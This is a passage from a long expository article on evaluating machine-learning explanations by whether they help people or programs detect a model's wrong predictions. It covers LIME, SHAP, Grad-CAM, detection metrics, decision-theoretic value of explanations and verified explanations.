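# Judging Explanations by Whether They Help Detect a Model's Wrong Predictions

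## The criterion and the usual ways of judging explanations

Machine-learning models such as neural networks turn an input (a photograph, a sentence, a patient's record) into a prediction through a very large number of numerical operations, without giving reasons for it. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply those reasons. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a human can understand. They counted 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that each introduced a method for producing explanations. Researchers disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Most judge an explanation by how convincing people find it, or by how well it matches the model on an automatic test. Another criterion is whether it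 helps someone tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

The same explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran a photograph of an acoustic guitar through Inception, Google's image classifier. Its top answer was "electric guitar", with probability 0.32, followed by the correct answer at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. Their explanation method picked out the patches of the image that contributed most to "electric guitar", including the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues regarded this as a success because, in their view, the explanation increases trust in the classifier by showing that it is not behaving unreasonably, even though its answer is wrong.

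The explanation is good in some ways. A fretboard is a sensible basis for predicting "guitar", and if those patches did drive the score, the explanation is also accurate. A developer might learn from it that the network confuses two instruments that share a part. But it doesn't help a user decide whether to accept "electric guitar", since both kinds of guitar have fretboards. Any extra trust it creates is misplaced here because the prediction is wrong.

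In a second example from the same paper, explanations helped people judge a model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow. Of 27 people, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. But the explanation would presumably also highlight snow when the classifier correctly identified a wolf in snow, so the highlighting is better evidence of a bad model than of a wrong prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves separate trusting a model from trusting a prediction, and the error-detection criterion is about individual predictions.

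### Forms of explanation

Both examples use feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the prediction. The method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The procedure cuts the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model *g* to the results, choosing the weights that minimise

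$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here *f(z)* is the model's output on the altered copy *z*, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts are present. The factor π(*z*) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original, so the fit only has to hold near the input. A cap on the number of non-zero weights (ten, for the guitar) keeps the result readable. The presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned pictures "retro".

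SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the same linear form but fixes the scores by principle. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

Provably, only one set of scores φ meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's actual output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes but the feature's contribution stays the same or grows. These scores are the Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it joins the features already included, across every order in which the features could be added.

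Suppose a sentiment model gives 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". Adding "not" to the empty text changes the output by −0.1, and adding it to "good" changes the output by −0.8, so "not" gets the average, −0.45, as its score. The same calculation gives "good" a score of +0.05. Adding both scores to the empty text's 0.5 gives 0.1, as it should, because that is the model's output for "not good".

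Kernel SHAP finds these values with a weighted regression like LIME's. With *M* features, of which |*z′*| are present, the weight on a copy is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the copy with no features and the copy with all of them, so the fit must be exact at both. The theorem does not specify what should replace a missing feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Kernel SHAP by default takes replacements from a fixed reference, and so assumes that features vary independently of one another.

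*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a common alternative for image networks. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small feature maps, each recording where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM measures how much a chosen class's score would change with each map (the gradient) and averages this over the map's positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap marks the places that raise the class's score. It is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks tested, and doesn't show what about those places mattered.

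Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether a sharpened version of these heatmaps helps people trust the right model. Fifty-four online workers compared explanations from a stronger and a weaker network and favoured the stronger by 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. The comparison used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it tested whether the explanations help people choose between models but could not test whether they help people catch errors.

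Another form of explanation is a minimal sufficient feature set, a group of input features that guarantees the prediction regardless of the other features, but would not if any feature in the group were removed. For example, an applicant's income and missed payments form such a set if together they guarantee that a lending model will reject the application, but neither does alone. An explanation can also be a circuit, a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour.

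A written justification is the reasoning or argument that a language model shows the reader along with its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes systems that predict first and then explain, systems that explain first, and systems that train the two together. Only text generated before the answer could have caused it, though Sun notes that even a coherent reasoning trace can be a rationalisation.

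### Plausibility, faithfulness and their stand-ins

Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate explanations, or by having annotators mark the words or regions that justify a decision and checking how much the explanation overlaps with those marks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of HateExplain, a benchmark whose annotators highlight the parts of a text behind their own judgement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics, finds that most authors list plausibility as a requirement for an interpretable explanation. The check is often informal. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three of the papers introducing a method offered only anecdotal evidence, while one in five included a user study.

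Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg contrasted it with plausibility and warned that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Schuff, Adel and colleagues use a thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) to show how independent faithfulness and plausibility are. If a model with a faithful and convincing explanation is replaced by one that reaches its decisions differently, and the text of the explanation is kept, the explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

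Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly in a large network, so they use automatic surrogate measures. Two common ones for highlighted words are comprehensiveness, which tests whether the model's confidence in its answer drops when those words are deleted, and sufficiency, which tests whether the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept. Sun cautions that such edits can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and that each test checks for only one kind of dependence.

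Deletion tests can give odd results. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, applied one called Pixel Flipping to VGG-16, a standard image network. Accuracy fell faster when they masked pixels at random than when they masked the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. By this test, a random ranking explains the network better than Grad-CAM does, a conclusion that Wang and Wang reject.

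A simulated user is another surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of a model's features untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. They then checked whether a program using the explanation classified the prediction the same way. LIME did well, but a prediction that is untrustworthy in this sense can still be right.

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict a model's output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by asking language models to predict another model's answers to altered questions. Stronger predictors gained about 5 percentage points from seeing the model's own explanation, and weaker open-source ones gained about 11 to 12. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the answer to change when it stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved that bias. This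 is solid evidence that such explanations carry information about the model, but it doesn't establish whether they carry information about its errors. Someone who has learned that the network outputs "electric guitar" whenever a fretboard is present can predict its answers well and may still not know which of them are wrong.

### Why a faithful explanation can look bad

Plausibility ratings partly measure the model's accuracy, which is a known confound. If a model makes a prediction for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will show that reason, and people will rate the explanation poorly. Nauta and colleagues collect this argument from several authors. An unreasonable-looking explanation may point to a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and people cannot tell which by inspection alone. An explanation method applied to a strong classifier will probably get better ratings than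 an equally faithful method applied to a weak one.

Wang and Wang show that a faithful explanation's score can change greatly while the model's predictions stay the same. They trained a sparse linear classifier on handwritten digits. Each pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, so the explanation is faithful by construction. It scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most influential pixel falls inside a box around the object. They then changed the weights on the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every class. This raised all the class scores by the same amount, so every prediction stayed the same and accuracy remained at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell to zero.

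The altered classifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the original, so its explanations become completely implausible without any increase in error. Wang and Wang produced a more extreme case by adding perturbations to images, too small for people to see, that were designed to make an untrained VGG-16 classify them correctly. The untrained network classified 99.956% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with 72.230% for the trained network on ordinary images, but its heatmaps looked less sensible than the trained network's.

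The confound would be useful if wrong predictions reliably came with strange explanations, because a strange explanation would then be a warning. Jin and colleagues take this view of medical imaging in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022). They want clinicians to verify a system's decisions and spot possible errors by judging how plausible the explanation is. That works only if the explanation is faithful and the model's mistakes have odd-looking causes. The guitar example doesn't meet the second condition, and neither do some of the VGG-16 mistakes that Selvaraju and colleagues examined. They concluded from those mistakes that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Some of the mistakes came from ambiguous categories in the dataset.

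Written justifications may also be unfaithful, because a language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes how a convincing explanation may conceal the factors that produced a prediction. In the user study of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a reasoning trace or its summary helpful tended to believe the answer, and they were worse at detecting wrong ones. When they found the text unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, which helped them because most of the answers in those cases were wrong. Plausibility was therefore some indication of whether an answer was correct, but not enough to protect the readers whom the text had persuaded.

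AI judges are open to the same influence. In one set of image questions in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when no explanation was given and 57.5% when the answers came with a plain explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects on principle to pursuing plausibility, arguing that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

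### Error detection as a criterion

The alternative is to measure the thing the user wants to know. Let *x* be an input, *f(x)* the model's prediction and *y* the true answer, and define

$$T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under the error-detection criterion, an explanation *e* of the prediction is good to the extent that it helps predict *T*. The predictor may be a detector, a program that uses *x*, *f(x)* and *e* to score how likely the prediction is to be wrong. It may also be a person who accepts or rejects the prediction, which amounts to a score with two values.

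One advantage of this definition is that anyone with the correct answers can compute *T*, whereas faithfulness has no agreed ground truth in a large network. The definition also makes an explanation's quality depend on the reader, since the same heatmap will help a radiologist and a layman to different degrees.

The criterion does not require faithfulness. A border that turned red whenever the model gave its prediction a low probability would do well without explaining anything. An explanation must therefore also beat the confidence baseline, a detector that uses only that probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established this baseline, and its results also show how the standard measures behave.

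### Measuring error detection

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 50 are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and falsely flags 20% of the correct predictions will flag 40 errors and 190 correct predictions. A reviewer who checks all 230 flags will find that only 40 of them, or 17%, are real errors.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. With 500 wrong predictions instead of 50, the same detector would raise 400 true flags and 100 false ones, so 80% of its flags would be correct. An experiment that shows participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions can therefore make a method look far more practical than it would be on an accurate model.

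Accuracy is a poor measure here. The detector in the example judges 800 of the 1,000 predictions correctly, while a useless detector that never flagged anything would judge 950 correctly. Researchers therefore prefer measures that cover every threshold. The best known is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct predictions flagged. It equals the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the detector above could only flag or not flag, its AUROC would be 0.8, whatever the base rate.

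The area under the precision-recall curve does take the base rate into account. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors (17% in the example) and recall is the share of errors caught (80%). A random detector scores roughly the error rate itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both measures for the confidence baseline on three image datasets:

| Dataset | Model's error rate | AUROC | Precision-recall area for errors | Same area, random detector |
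|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

CIFAR-100 has the lowest AUROC, meaning the detector separates errors from correct predictions least well there. It still has the highest precision-recall area because there are many more errors to find. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that this area can rise either because detection improved or because the model got worse, which makes it a risky way to compare models with different error rates.

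A third measure, false alarms at 95% detection, is the share of correct predictions that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the errors. If that share were 60% in the running example, a reviewer would get 570 false alarms while finding 47 or 48 errors. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines the measure in this direction, for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) uses the name FPR95 for the reverse, the share of errors that pass as correct when the threshold lets through 95% of the correct predictions. Because the two measures are not interchangeable, readers need to check which one a paper reports.

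Risk-coverage curves suit a system that hands doubtful cases to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. If the system in the example sets aside its 230 flagged predictions, it accepts 770, of which 10 are wrong. Coverage is then 77%, and the risk falls from 5% to 1.3%. Repeating this calculation at every threshold gives the curve, and a smaller area under it is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes the area by ranking predictions from least to most suspect and averaging the error rate among the first *k* over all values of *k*. It also reports the risk at fixed coverages from 50% to 90%.

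Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this average gives too much weight to confident errors. A mistake ranked first makes the error rate 100% at *k* = 1 and still contributes 50% at *k* = 2, whereas a mistake ranked last enters the average only once, divided by the total number of predictions. They propose counting accepted errors as a share of all predictions, accepted or not, which gives 1% in the example. This changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

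They also fault AUROC for ignoring the underlying model's accuracy, since a classifier with many obvious errors can outscore one with a few subtle errors. This is a serious problem when choosing a whole system, but it matters much less when a study holds the model and its predictions fixed and compares detection with and without an explanation. AUROC is a fair summary of that comparison if the study also reports the error rate, which readers need to work out how many flagged predictions would actually be wrong.

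## What an explanation can add to the input and the confidence score

AUROC measures how well a score separates errors from correct predictions, but not how much that separation helps someone who has to act on the predictions. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can quantify that benefit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it could improve a decision.

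### The value of an explanation in a decision

A decision problem in this framework has an unknown state of the world, a set of possible actions, a payoff for each combination of action and state, and a prior probability for each state. In its medical example, the state is whether a patient has a disease, and the physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff for ordering a biopsy is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and the payoff for not ordering one is a fixed value in between. For error detection, the state *T* is whether the model's prediction is correct, and the actions are to accept or reject the prediction.

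A signal is anything the decision-maker sees before acting, such as the input, the prediction or an explanation. The best expected payoff with a signal *V* is

$$R(V) = \sum_v P(v)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,T) \mid V=v\big]$$

where *u* is the payoff. For each value the signal can take, the formula finds the action with the highest expected payoff, and it then averages over the values. The value of an explanation *E* to someone who already has information *B* is the gain, *R(B, E)* − *R(B)*. This assumes an agent who knows how often each signal goes with each state and always picks the best action, so *R* is a ceiling on what any real person could earn from the same information.

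Suppose an image classifier gives every prediction the same confidence, so the confidence baseline can't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Half of the predictions are based on the object in the picture and are 98% accurate, and the other half are based on the background and are 70% accurate. The user gains 1 point for accepting a right prediction, loses 5 for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for rejecting a prediction. An explanation shows the user which part of the picture a prediction is based on.

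| What the user knows | Accuracy | Expected payoff from accepting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the basis | 84% | 0.84 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 | Accept |
| It rests on the object | 98% | 0.98 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.88 | Accept |
| It rests on the background | 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 × 5 = −0.80 | Reject |

Without the explanation, the user's best option is to accept every prediction, which earns 0.04 per prediction. With it, the user earns 0.88 on half of the predictions and 0 on the other half, an average of 0.44. The explanation therefore adds 0.40 per prediction. Someone who could recognise every error would earn 0.84, so the explanation provides half of the possible gain. It also raises AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.76.

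Unlike AUROC, the payoff depends on the stakes. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer were only 1, the user would do best to accept the background predictions too, and the explanation would not raise the payoff. It raises the payoff only when the penalty is between about 2.3 and 49. Above 49, even the object predictions are too risky to accept. When nobody can settle on one set of payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest a worst-case calculation over many decision problems that differ in how sure the agent must be before switching actions.

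### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The user in this example needed help to find out what a prediction rested on. Someone who knew the model completely and could calculate without limit would work it out from the picture. Suppose a method computes the explanation *e* from the input *x* and the model *f*. Anyone who has *x* and *f* can then compute *e* as well, so

$$P(T=1 \mid x, f, e) = P(T=1 \mid x, f)$$

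The explanation doesn't change the probability of an error, so it doesn't change the best action or the expected payoff, and therefore has no value to this reasoner.

Guo and colleagues use a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell to prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds no value for decisions. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other, possibly by adding noise, without knowing the right answer. By Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), garbling a signal cannot raise the expected payoff in any decision problem. The input, model and explanation together are a garbling of the input and model alone, since anyone can compute the explanation from those two. The input and model alone are also a garbling of all three, since anyone can discard the explanation, so the two signals are worth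 the same. The argument also covers methods that use randomness, such as LIME with its random deletions, as long as the randomness is independent of the right answer.

By the same reasoning, Guo and colleagues show that even the model's prediction is useless to an ideal agent who sees everything the model sees, because such an agent already knows how likely each answer is for every input. The result about explanations rules out one reason for valuing them, that they add new facts about the case, but it isn't evidence that they are useless in practice. Offering someone an explanation makes sense only if we assume the person falls short of the ideal.

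An explanation can also give even an ideal reasoner new information when the reasoner doesn't know which model is being used, because the input and output may not reveal it. Guo and colleagues trained two language models on online comments, one on toxic comments and one on the rest. A language model standing in for a human judge then had to identify which of the two had produced a given text. The explanations listed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate parts that people can try to name. The judge's accuracy improved slightly, by 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five.

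Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) find a similar limit for people in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Once a person has seen the prediction, an explanation derived only from the model cannot improve their understanding of the model's errors unless they have some intuition about the task. They imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to judge a model that sorts texts by topic. Highlighting the word "basketball" shows the alien that the model connects this string with sports, but not whether the connection is right.

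An alien could detect errors better, though, if it had a record of which past predictions were right. It could learn that the model is often wrong when relying on a certain string, without learning what the string means. A program that detects errors can learn in much the same way. The reader needs some link between explanations and errors, and understanding the task is only one way to find it.

### Limited readers and outside knowledge

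Ordinary information theory does not account for the computation needed to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) address this gap in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, using an example from cryptography. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other, but any real reader can use only the decrypted text.

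They make this precise by fixing a family 𝒱 of prediction rules that the reader is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. The reader's uncertainty about *T* after seeing a signal *B* is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g[B](T)\big]$$

Here *g[B](T)* is the probability that a rule *g* assigns to the true value of *T*, so the formula measures how well the best available rule predicts *T*. Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, usable information reduces to the classical measure, and processing the data can never increase it, but processing can increase it if 𝒱 is smaller. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) draws the same distinction for observers with limited time.

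An explanation can make information usable to a reader who couldn't extract it alone, as decryption does. LIME, for example, runs the model thousands of times, which no user could do in their head, and summarizes the results in a few weights. A linear detector that can't identify wrong predictions from the pixels may be able to identify them from those weights.

Guo and colleagues describe how explanations could help people with different limitations. A misinformed agent gets only noisy information from the input, and may find the explanation easier to connect with the right answer than the input itself. A misoptimising agent has sound beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action, and can compare the highlighted features with its own reasons to judge whether to follow the model. An agent that doesn't know how inputs or predictions relate to the truth would benefit only if the explanation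 directly gave information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Guo and colleagues' chest X-ray example suggests that some explanations convey little directly. Seeing the patient's features raises the ideal agent's payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of its payoff without them. On their own, LIME, SHAP and two kinds of explanation by similar cases each raised the payoff by far less, though the similar cases helped more than LIME and SHAP. A physician would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation may be useful together with the input even if it reveals little by itself.

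The other source of value is knowledge from outside the model. In the invented example, the user has to know that background predictions are right only 70% of the time, a figure that can only come from cases with known answers. Chen and colleagues recommend including such figures in the explanation, for example that a detector of fake hotel reviews is 90% accurate when it relies on the word "Chicago". *Beyond Predictions* (2025) trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, on whether another model's predictions were correct. The tree shows where the model is likely to fail and which features are associated with those failures.

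People's own intuitions about what the model should use are less dependable, and they help only if they correlate with the model's errors. Chen and colleagues point out that the word "Chicago" is a real clue to whether a review in this dataset is fake. The fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who doesn't see this connection may well distrust a prediction that relies on the word.

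Extra information can also do harm. Xu and colleagues' measure never falls below zero because they assume that the predictor can ignore whatever it doesn't need, but people may not be able to. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish the value an explanation could have from its behavioural value, the change in people's actual performance. They reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which highlighting the model's most influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped, so something other than information about the model may have produced much of the benefit.

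In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues could account for this using the decisions people made before they saw any explanation. Those decisions already contained nearly all the relevant information in the explanations, except for one type of explanation on one set of reviews. Researchers could run this check before recruiting anyone for the main experiment.

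### Explanations that repeat the confidence score

An explanation that only repeats the confidence score, like a border that turns red at low confidence, can detect errors well without explaining anything. The remedy is to count only added value. Let *B* be everything the detector or person has without the explanation, including the input, the prediction and its confidence, and let *S* be a measure of detection such as AUROC. Then

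$$\text{added value} = S(B, e) - S(B)$$

An explanation that only repeats the confidence score adds nothing, because *B* already contains that score. In the invented example, the explanation would be "84%" every time, and the user would still earn 0.04.

Comparing *S(e)* with *S(B)* instead would be a mistake. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows why in research on what language models represent. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from the activity in one layer of a network, and compare it with a probe given only the word. A layer that encoded the part of speech only where the word leaves it ambiguous would score lower in this comparison, even though it holds exactly the information the word lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give one probe both the word and the layer, and subtract the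 score of a probe given only the word.

A new method of comparison changed the results for ELMo, an early language model. By the usual comparison, ELMo's first contextual layer held 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond what the word itself provides, and its second held 0.16. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent gap. Similarly, an explanation may be a worse detector of errors than the confidence score and still help detect errors that the score misses.

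The baseline has to include the input as well as the confidence score, because highlighted words reveal something about the text they come from. A detector might use them to learn that texts on certain topics are hard, without using any information about the model's reasons. Xi Ye and Greg Durrett checked for this by removing the attribution scores from an error detector while keeping its other features. Even with this check, a measured gain applies only to the detector tested. A weak detector may need an explanation to find a pattern that a stronger one would find from the input alone, so a reported gain means little without a description of the detector and how well it was trained.

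Estimates of the ideal payoff can be too high. If every image in a dataset is different, an agent that memorises the answers looks perfect. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar inputs and checking the result on held-out cases.

Written explanations can also repeat the answer instead of the confidence score. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, give the example of a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator". The sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" supports the answer but gives no reason for it. Two earlier measures gave such sentences high scores, because a program that reads them can easily predict the answer. The REV score instead measures how much an explanation adds to an empty restatement *b* of the question and answer:

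$$\text{REV} = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

Here *r* is the explanation, *y* is the answer it is meant to support, and *g* and *g′* are language models trained to predict answers with and without *r*. REV gives no credit for repetition, but it isn't an error detector, because it is also positive when *r* gives good new reasons for a model's wrong answer.

Some explanations leave out information that the confidence score contains. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) shows that a single minimal sufficient feature set can cover both very confident and very uncertain predictions, because it guarantees only which class the model will choose. A user who saw only this guarantee could easily become overconfident. This is a reason to test an explanation together with the confidence score, not as a replacement for it.

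### Faithful explanations with no added value

An explanation can be completely faithful to a model without helping to detect its errors. Suppose a lending model approves everyone with a high income and no missed payments. It approves two applicants with identical records, one of whom repays while the other loses their job and defaults. Both approvals have the same complete and accurate explanation. No explanation of this model could have shown which applicant would default, because the job loss was not in the input.

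An explanation can also give a sound reason for a wrong answer when the model's rule is good but imperfect, as with the fretboard in the guitar photograph. Such an explanation can pass the simulatability test of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* without giving any sign of an error, because an error is a mismatch between the model and the world, and a faithful explanation describes only the model. An explanation that scores zero on the error-detection test therefore doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer, but it could still be true.

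### Predicting future failures

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious version of the criterion for claims about a model's internal mechanisms. They argue that an interpretation must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must also be reproducible across repeated analyses and on unfamiliar inputs, and it must let researchers predict where the model will fail.

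The main example is a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must become either masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a harmful bias, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly, but they lead to different predictions for sentences about a female doctor, which the model would mistranslate only if the neuron responds to doctors. On this view, an interpretation gains credibility by correctly predicting such cases before anyone has tested them.

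The argument is good, within limits, because a forecast of failure can turn out wrong, whereas someone can tell a convincing story about almost any output afterward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it, and *Position* (2026) includes falsifiable claims in a proposed checklist for reviewers.

Lee and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but they rate four current methods against the three requirements. The methods are sparse autoencoders, probing, attention maps (which show the words a model gives most weight to) and concept bottlenecks (models built to pass their decisions through concepts chosen by experts). None meets all three requirements, and none gets an unqualified yes for prediction.

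Successful prediction is also weaker evidence about mechanisms than the argument suggests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that different changes in a model's internal geometry could produce the same pattern of failures. The problem is more general. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar effect in the language model BERT. Even when BERT's weights were random, so that it had learned nothing, a probe could predict the sentiment of film-review sentences with some success. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) likewise found that a method for inferring the properties of words scored highly even on random or corrupted features.

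To test an interpretation fairly, researchers would repeat the analysis on a randomised copy of the network and see whether the forecasts get worse. They would also change the supposed mechanism directly and check that the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Even these checks may not identify a single mechanism, since large networks can contain several that could each produce the same behaviour.

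That uncertainty may not matter to a user who only wants to know when to distrust the model. A forecast that translations about female doctors will often be wrong is useful in the same way as the 70% figure for background predictions, whether or not the neuron is the true cause. But the added-value rule still applies. Someone who noticed that the training data contained no female doctors could have made the same forecast without looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recommends starting with the simplest methods and turning to more complex ones only when those fail. By that standard, an interpretation should get credit for predicting the failures that checking the data and the confidence scores would have missed.

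## Experiments in which a program reads explanations to find misclassified inputs

Giving explanations to a program is the simplest way to check whether they reveal errors that the confidence score misses. A program can go through thousands of predictions, and it won't accept one just because the explanation looks sensible. If it detects errors better with explanations than without them, the explanations contain information about errors that this program can use, though people may not be able to.

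### Turning explanations into numbers

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Researchers run a trained model on inputs with known answers and record which predictions are wrong. They compute an explanation for each prediction and reduce it to one or more numbers, such as how many pixels it includes or how much influence it assigns to verbs. They then set a threshold on a single number, or train a small classifier to predict from several numbers whether the model is right. Finally, they test this detector on new inputs and compare its performance with the confidence baseline.

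Reducing an explanation to numbers discards much of it. A detector that receives only a pixel count cannot distinguish an explanation that highlights a fretboard from one that highlights snow. If such a detector fails, the explanation may still contain useful information.

Many studies compare an explanation-based detector only with the model's confidence score. The detector often has other advantages, such as past errors to learn from or access to a second model, so outperforming that score does not by itself show that the explanations help.

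### Counting the pixels that must stay fixed

In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues present VeriX+, a program that produces verified explanations for neural networks. A verified explanation is a minimal sufficient feature set with a limit on how much the other features may vary. It divides the pixels of an image *x* into a set *A*, which is the explanation, and a set *B* of all the other pixels. The prediction must stay the same for every image *x′* that satisfies

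$$x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for } i \in A, \qquad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } i \in B$$

and moving any single pixel from *A* to *B* would break this guarantee. For handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues set ε to 5%. LIME tries out a sample of altered images, whereas VeriX+ uses Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, to establish that no permitted change can alter the prediction.

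The search gradually moves pixels into *B*. Suppose an image has four pixels, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. VeriX+ first checks whether varying *a* and *b* together could change the prediction. If Marabou proves that it could not, both pixels go into *B* and stay free to vary in every later check. VeriX+ then checks *c* and *d* together. If the prediction could now change, VeriX+ splits the pair. If varying *c* along with *a* and *b* could change the prediction, but varying *d* along with them could not, then *d* also goes into *B*, and the explanation is the single pixel *c*.

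The original VeriX tested pixels one at a time, which takes 784 checks for an image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Testing pixels in groups takes far fewer checks when large parts of the image are irrelevant, but about twice as many in the worst case. Pixels tested early are easier to discard because few others are varying at the same time, so VeriX+ calculates bounds on how far each pixel could move the network's output and starts with those that could move it least. On one traffic-sign network, this order cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356. The size of an explanation therefore depends partly on the search, so a threshold chosen for one search would not suit another.

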